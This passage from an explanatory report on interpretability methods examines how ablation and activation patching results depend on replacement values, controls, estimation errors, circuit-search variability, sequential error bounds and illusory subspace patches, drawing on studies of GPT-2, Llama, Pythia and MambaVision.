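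*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares how much disabling a circuit harms performance on its own task with how much it harms performance on other tasks. For circuits found by one search method, the difference averaged only 5.4 points with one kind of ablation and 6.9 points with another. Such small differences suggest that the model also uses many of their components for other tasks, or that few of the components matter much to the circuit's own task.

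Scores on some benchmarks also fall after almost any serious damage to the model. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports tests on two models that combine attention with another way of passing information between tokens. GSM8K scores fell to 0% in nearly every test that disabled a whole group of components. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by less than 6% in most conditions and rose in one. The researchers could have disabled almost any of these groups and found that GSM8K "depends" on it.

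Random components are a weak control here too. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranked attention heads by synergy, roughly how much information they carry jointly but not separately. Adding noise to the top quarter of heads did much more harm than adding it to random heads. The ranking did not select heads for any particular ability, so the extra harm reflects their general importance.

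Patching can link a component to a specific task when disabling it cannot. In the earlier example about pens, a successful patch would show that a component carries information about the calculation, even if it also serves other tasks. Disabling the component would show only that the model needs it for something.

### The cost of joint interventions

When components are redundant or interact, researchers need to intervene on several at once, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. The table compares GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024.

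| Heads disabled together | Combinations with 144 heads | Combinations with 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 10,296 | 523,776 |
| 3 | 487,344 | 178,433,024 |

If a benchmark took one minute to run, testing every head in the larger model would take about 17 hours. Testing every pair would take about a year, and every set of three about 340 years. Testing neurons would take far longer, because there are many more of them than heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that methods guaranteed to account for all interactions are impractical for current models.

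Researchers can reduce the number of runs by testing only some combinations. Conditional co-ablation needs two shared runs and two more for each candidate head. With 24 main heads already known in the larger model, that makes 2,002 runs, or about 33 hours in the same example. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* describes another method, ranking heads by their individual effects and then searching for combinations among the top ones, but acknowledges that this may miss the best combination. It would also overlook components A and B, which have no individual effect.

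The option that takes the least compute is to disable every component that might carry out the ability in a single run. A large set is more likely to include any backups or small contributors, so an unchanged score is stronger evidence that the benchmark does not require the ability. But it is also more likely to include components that other abilities depend on. For example, Han and colleagues' interventions became less specific when they replaced more neurons. A drop after a large joint ablation therefore requires stricter controls than a drop after a small one, including testing on other benchmarks in the same format and ablating equally large sets of components that matter for other tasks.

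## How results depend on methods, controls and the model tested

Two research groups can disable the same attention heads in the same model, run the same benchmark and report very different drops in score if they replace the heads' activations with different values. The interpretation of a drop also depends on what the groups compare it with and how they chose the heads.

### What replaces the missing activation

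*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing an activation can lower a score, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model treat one item like another, or can conflict with information from other components. Such conflicts produce combinations of activations that never occurred in training, so later layers may handle them badly for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

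Suppose one number in a head's output is close to 12 after a singular noun and close to 8 after a plural one. Zero ablation sets it to 0 and mean ablation sets it to 10. Neither value occurs normally, though 10 is less extreme. Resample ablation inserts a value that does occur, but on about half the items it is the value for the wrong kind of noun, which conflicts with any other component that tracks whether the noun is singular.

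Li and Janson's alternative, optimal ablation, uses the constant that does the least harm:

best constant = the value c that minimises the average loss with the component fixed at c

The loss measures how far the damaged model's predictions are from the intact model's, averaged over the items in a task. The constant is the same for every item, so it carries no information about any of them. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, and the loss under resample ablation is the average of the losses from many constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best one. Any loss these three methods add beyond that of the best constant must therefore come from spoofing.

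When GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the right name, the loss from optimal ablation of the median component was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resample ablation and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. By this account, at least two thirds of the damage under these three common methods was spoofing. Much less of the damage was spoofing when activations were patched in from a closely matched prompt with different names, where optimal ablation produced 88.9% of the loss.

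The choice of replacement can also change which components look important. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson hid the subject of a factual question and restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time. With random noise, the usual way to hide the subject, the best group recovered 20.2% of the probability of the right answer. With an optimal constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while the average for groups in the middle of the network fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

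Optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with a fitted constant, gives a lower bound on the component's importance. If most answers on a benchmark are B, the constant could push the model towards B and make up for some of the component's contribution. The constant also has to be refitted for every set of components and every task.

No ablation method always does the most damage. Zero ablation typically did more damage than resample ablation in GPT-2 small, but resample ablation did more when Han and colleagues disabled neurons for formal reasoning. Performance drops are therefore not comparable between studies that replaced activations in different ways.

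### Controls of equal size

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) used a control that matched the size of the disturbance, instead of disabling an equal number of random components. They used 50,000 photographs to test image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which scan a sequence in order.

Mean ablation changes a block's output by some list of numbers, for example (3, −1, 0). Their control leaves the output in place and adds the same numbers in a shuffled order, such as (−1, 0, 3). The disturbance has the same size and enters at the same point, but has no relation to what the block computed. They then calculate:

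content effect = accuracy under the shuffled control − accuracy under the real ablation

The table shows the accuracy lost in the smallest model, MambaVision-T. The group controls use the same shuffle for neighbouring blocks, so that their disturbances add up as they do in the real ablation.

| Blocks disabled | Real ablation | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|
| The single most damaging block | 1.13 points | 1.29 points |
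| All six Mamba blocks | 3.90 points | 1.80 points |
| All six attention blocks | 20.58 points | 7.81 points |

The drop in performance from disabling the block in the first row mainly shows that the network is fragile at that point, because an equally large disturbance that left the block's output in place did at least as much harm. Without that control, the block would have appeared to be the most important in the model. Only one of the twelve blocks caused significantly more damage than its control when disabled. Disabling all the attention blocks together, however, removed something the controls did not, which fits the redundancy described earlier.

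Intervening on these blocks did little damage, averaging 0.34 points each, so Kousar and Zia also compared the typical content effect with the typical damage. The ratio of content effect to damage was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, and 0.24 and 0.91 for two classifiers that use only attention. The control can therefore detect content, but the share of the damage that content explains varies widely between networks. Language models may not resemble MambaVision.

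Shuffling can also be too harsh a control. In the first layer of one attention-only classifier, it lowered the score by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by 1.4, because shuffling moved large values into positions that normally hold small ones. Kousar and Zia checked for this with a second control that flips the signs of some numbers without moving them, and it gave similar results in MambaVision. They also found that a single random shuffle is unreliable. In the largest MambaVision model, the content of three blocks seemed to matter under one shuffle, but not under the average of ten.

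The choice of metric can reverse the result. Disabling one attention block lowered accuracy more than its control did, but it lowered the average log-probability of the right class less than the control did. Log-probability, like the logit difference, can change with the model's confidence even when its answer stays the same.

Adding the same control to a benchmark study would take little extra compute, since each shuffle takes one more run. It would show whether a mathematics score drops more than it would under any equally large disturbance. Researchers would still need a second benchmark to show that the lost content was mathematical.

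### Estimates in place of measurements

Patching every neuron separately takes at least one run per neuron, so many searches estimate the effects instead. The usual estimate, attribution patching, is the gradient-based score that Han and colleagues used to select neurons. It assumes that the answer changes at a constant rate throughout the patch.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for how that rate changes:

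corrected effect = gradient × change + ½ × curvature × change²

If the gradient is 0.2, the curvature 0.5 and the change 2, the usual estimate is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The extra term is ½ × 0.5 × 2² = 1.0, so the corrected estimate is 1.4. If the curvature stays constant, 1.4 is the exact effect, and the usual estimate is less than a third of it.

Most of the curvature comes from how later layers respond to the patch. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. They therefore differentiate through the whole network a second time, but only in the direction of the patch, which adds one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients). They split large patches into smaller steps and correct each one.

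The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Usual estimate | One correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
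| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for names in two of these models. However, a single step made the estimates for Pythia much worse, and errors on factual questions remained very large. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect, 27th by the usual estimate and 12th after the correction.

Zhang and Wang also use the size of the extra term, divided by the size of the usual estimate, as a warning sign. In the example above, this ratio is 2.5. In Pythia-410M, flagging estimates with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. A researcher could patch the flagged components directly.

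Errors of this kind affect the choice of components more than the measured drop in accuracy. Han and colleagues actually replaced the selected neurons before measuring accuracy, so a bad estimate could not have created the loss they reported. But it could have made them miss important neurons and so underestimate how much the ability depends on them.

### Different circuits, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two kinds of test item that produce different circuits also test different abilities. It used a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, and has to produce D. The researchers used words from four frequency bands and a mixed sample. They searched for a circuit three times in each of these five conditions and repeated this in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

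In the largest model, with 1.4 billion weights, circuits for different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366, where 1 would mean identical circuits. Two searches within the same band had an overlap of only 0.385, so repeating the search changed the circuit almost as much as switching to words from a different frequency band.

Makou and colleagues then tested what the differences do by starting from the connections found in all five conditions and adding those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the band where the search had found the added connections and by 73.3 points on the others, so connections that look specific to one band help with all of them. As a check, the researchers also trained small models to use two different rules, and the same procedure detected that difference.

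Makou and colleagues attribute the small remaining advantage to the use of resample ablation, because the advantage was not statistically significant with mean ablation. But in the three largest models, it was larger with mean ablation, at 5 to 7 points. Their evidence that the circuits are broadly interchangeable is much stronger than their evidence that no difference remains.

Accuracy also depends on which connections the experimenters leave intact. In the largest model, keeping only the connections common to all conditions gave about 12% accuracy. Keeping every outgoing connection of the components involved raised it to about 97%. Studies that keep or disable whole heads also treat all of a head's outgoing connections together, so a set of heads can seem sufficient because of connections that no search selected.

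Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that even a rule for breaking ties can change the conclusion of a circuit comparison. They trained models with about 416 million weights to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one that had 75% of its weights set to zero. For each task, they listed the ten most used attention heads in each model's circuit. The average overlap was 0.666, equivalent to sharing eight of the ten heads.

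Many heads had tied scores, however, and the software chose among them in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same head numbers in both models. When Sheng and Fu kept the same circuits and scores but broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, about one shared head in every two comparisons.

An intervention gave a clearer result than the lists did. In the model with most weights set to zero, Sheng and Fu disabled the components that appeared only in circuits for proofs combining several rules. Accuracy on those proofs fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the matching single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher.

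Different circuits for two benchmarks are weak evidence that the benchmarks measure different abilities. Researchers should compare the overlap between the two benchmarks' circuits with the overlap between circuits found in repeated searches on one benchmark. They should then disable each circuit and test the model on both benchmarks.

### Error bounds that allow for repeated checking

Researchers often look at results while an experiment is running and stop once the pattern seems clear. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that they fixed the number of tests in advance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts methods from sequential statistics to interventions on models. The researcher states which inputs and which interventions a claim covers, draws them at random and gives each test a score between 0 and 1. With a fixed number of tests n and an allowed error rate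 δ, the average is accurate to within:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 2,000 tests and an error rate δ of 5%, the margin is 0.030. To allow a check after every test, Asiaee divides the 5% among all possible stopping points by replacing δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which increases the margin at 2,000 tests to 0.070.

In a sharper method, the researcher imagines a gambler for each possible value of the true average. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether each new score will be above or below that value. If the value is correct, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out every value for which the gambler reaches 20 dollars. The remaining values form the interval, which is narrow when the scores vary little.

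In GPT-2 small, restoring 13 heads recovered an average of 97.2% of the clean result on the name task. The betting method gave a margin of about 0.005 after 2,000 tests. It took the betting method 102 tests to establish that recovery was at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,875.

Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they correct for it. If they test one intervention three times as often as planned, they give each of its results a third of the weight. If they search through all 144 heads and report the best one, they can divide the allowed error rate by 144.

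The formula for a fixed number of tests also applies to benchmark accuracy, with each item scored 0 or 1. A score on 100 randomly drawn items has a margin of error of almost 14 points. Exact methods for right-or-wrong answers give somewhat narrower intervals, and comparing the intact and damaged models item by item often narrows them further. Many differences reported in small samples could still be noise.

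An interval applies only to the kind of intervention the researcher chose. Asiaee swapped internal values between images in an image classifier and in a simplified copy of it, and checked whether the two models still gave the same answer. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee also notes that a precise estimate doesn't show that the metric captures the right causal structure.

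### An answer through an unused pathway

A patch can produce a large, repeatable effect and still mislead researchers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows how this can happen when they patch a direction, a particular combination of the numbers in an activation, instead of the whole activation.

Suppose an activation contains two numbers, u and v. u is 1 when the right answer is "Paris" and −1 when it is "Rome", but later layers ignore it. v is always 0, but if it changed, later layers would add 10 × v to the logit difference in favour of "Paris". The model therefore uses neither number to choose between the cities. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches from a Paris prompt into a Rome prompt.

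| What the researcher copies | u | v | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| u alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v alone | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both numbers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The sum u + v | 0 | 1 | 10 |

In the last row, the researcher patches along the direction that combines u and v equally. Since u + v is −1 in the Rome run and 1 in the Paris run, the patch raises the sum by 2, adding 1 to each number. This sets v to 1, a value it never has in normal use, and the model switches to "Paris". The difference in u has activated a dormant pathway. The researcher might conclude that the model stores the city in this direction, although the intact model doesn't use it.

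Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP layer that behaves this way on the name task. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching that direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

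The results on the name task partly support this objection, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also has a larger effect than patching the whole layer. Such a gap is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove an illusion. A layer might carry a useful signal and another that opposes it, and patching both could then have little effect even though the model uses each. But the objection does not resolve the problem in the table, where the effect depends entirely on a value that never occurs in normal use.

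Checking whether a patch is unusually large would not catch that case. The misleading patch changes each number by 1, which is a smaller overall change than the change of 2 in u from copying both numbers. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) recommends measuring how far patched activations depart from natural ones and testing the patch in several contexts, because a change that has no effect in one context can alter the answer in another. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* points out that nobody has ground truth for which patches to real networks succeeded for the right reason.

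An intervention can put part of a model into a state it could not reach by itself. This risk is greatest in studies that search for a direction, such as a direction for the carried digit in a sum. Replacing an attention head's whole output with its output from another prompt at least gives the head a state it can reach, though that state may conflict with the rest of the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) accordingly rate a successful targeted intervention as moderate evidence for a mechanism. For stronger evidence, they also look for tests of alternative pathways.

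### Which models and tasks the tests have reached

Most of the experiments on benchmark scores used models with between 1 and 10 billion weights. A few used larger models. Han and colleagues, for example, studied models with up to 123 billion weights. Studies of the methods themselves often use smaller models. Makou and colleagues tested models with up to 1.4 billion weights, Asiaee's language-model tests used only GPT-2 small, and Zhang and Wang used models with 124 million to 9 billion weights.

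Computing time is one reason. Zhang and Wang estimate that averaging gradients over many small steps, a standard way to refine patching estimates, would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task in an 8-billion-weight model. Their own correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours in the larger models they tested.

The tasks are also narrow. Most patching experiments use short prompts with a one-word answer, such as a name, a sum or an option letter. Zhang and Wang's prompt pairs differ in a single token or a swapped name, so each position in one prompt corresponds to the same position in the other. Long written solutions don't stay aligned, because once their wording differs, the fortieth token of one may belong to a different step from the fortieth token of the other. It is then unclear which activation to copy.

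Ablation doesn't require aligned text, and researchers have used it on written solutions to GSM8K problems. But the longer the solution, the harder it is to interpret a wrong final answer, because small losses compound across steps. At 99% reliability per step, only about half of 70-step solutions would be fully correct. A minor loss of fluency could then look like the loss of a reasoning ability. A model that checks its work could instead correct its errors, which would hide a real loss.

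Outsiders cannot run these tests on closed models. A developer that offers a model only through a website or a programming interface lets users send prompts and receive text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Those probabilities can help measure an effect, but users cannot change activations partway through the computation, which ablation and patching require, or access the weights, which gradient estimates require.

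A developer can run the tests itself or give selected researchers access to the model's internal values. Other groups would need the same access to repeat the work. Testing an open model with a similar score is a poor substitute, because models with equal scores can respond very differently to the same kind of ablation, as OLMo and Qwen did in Bayram's passphrase test.
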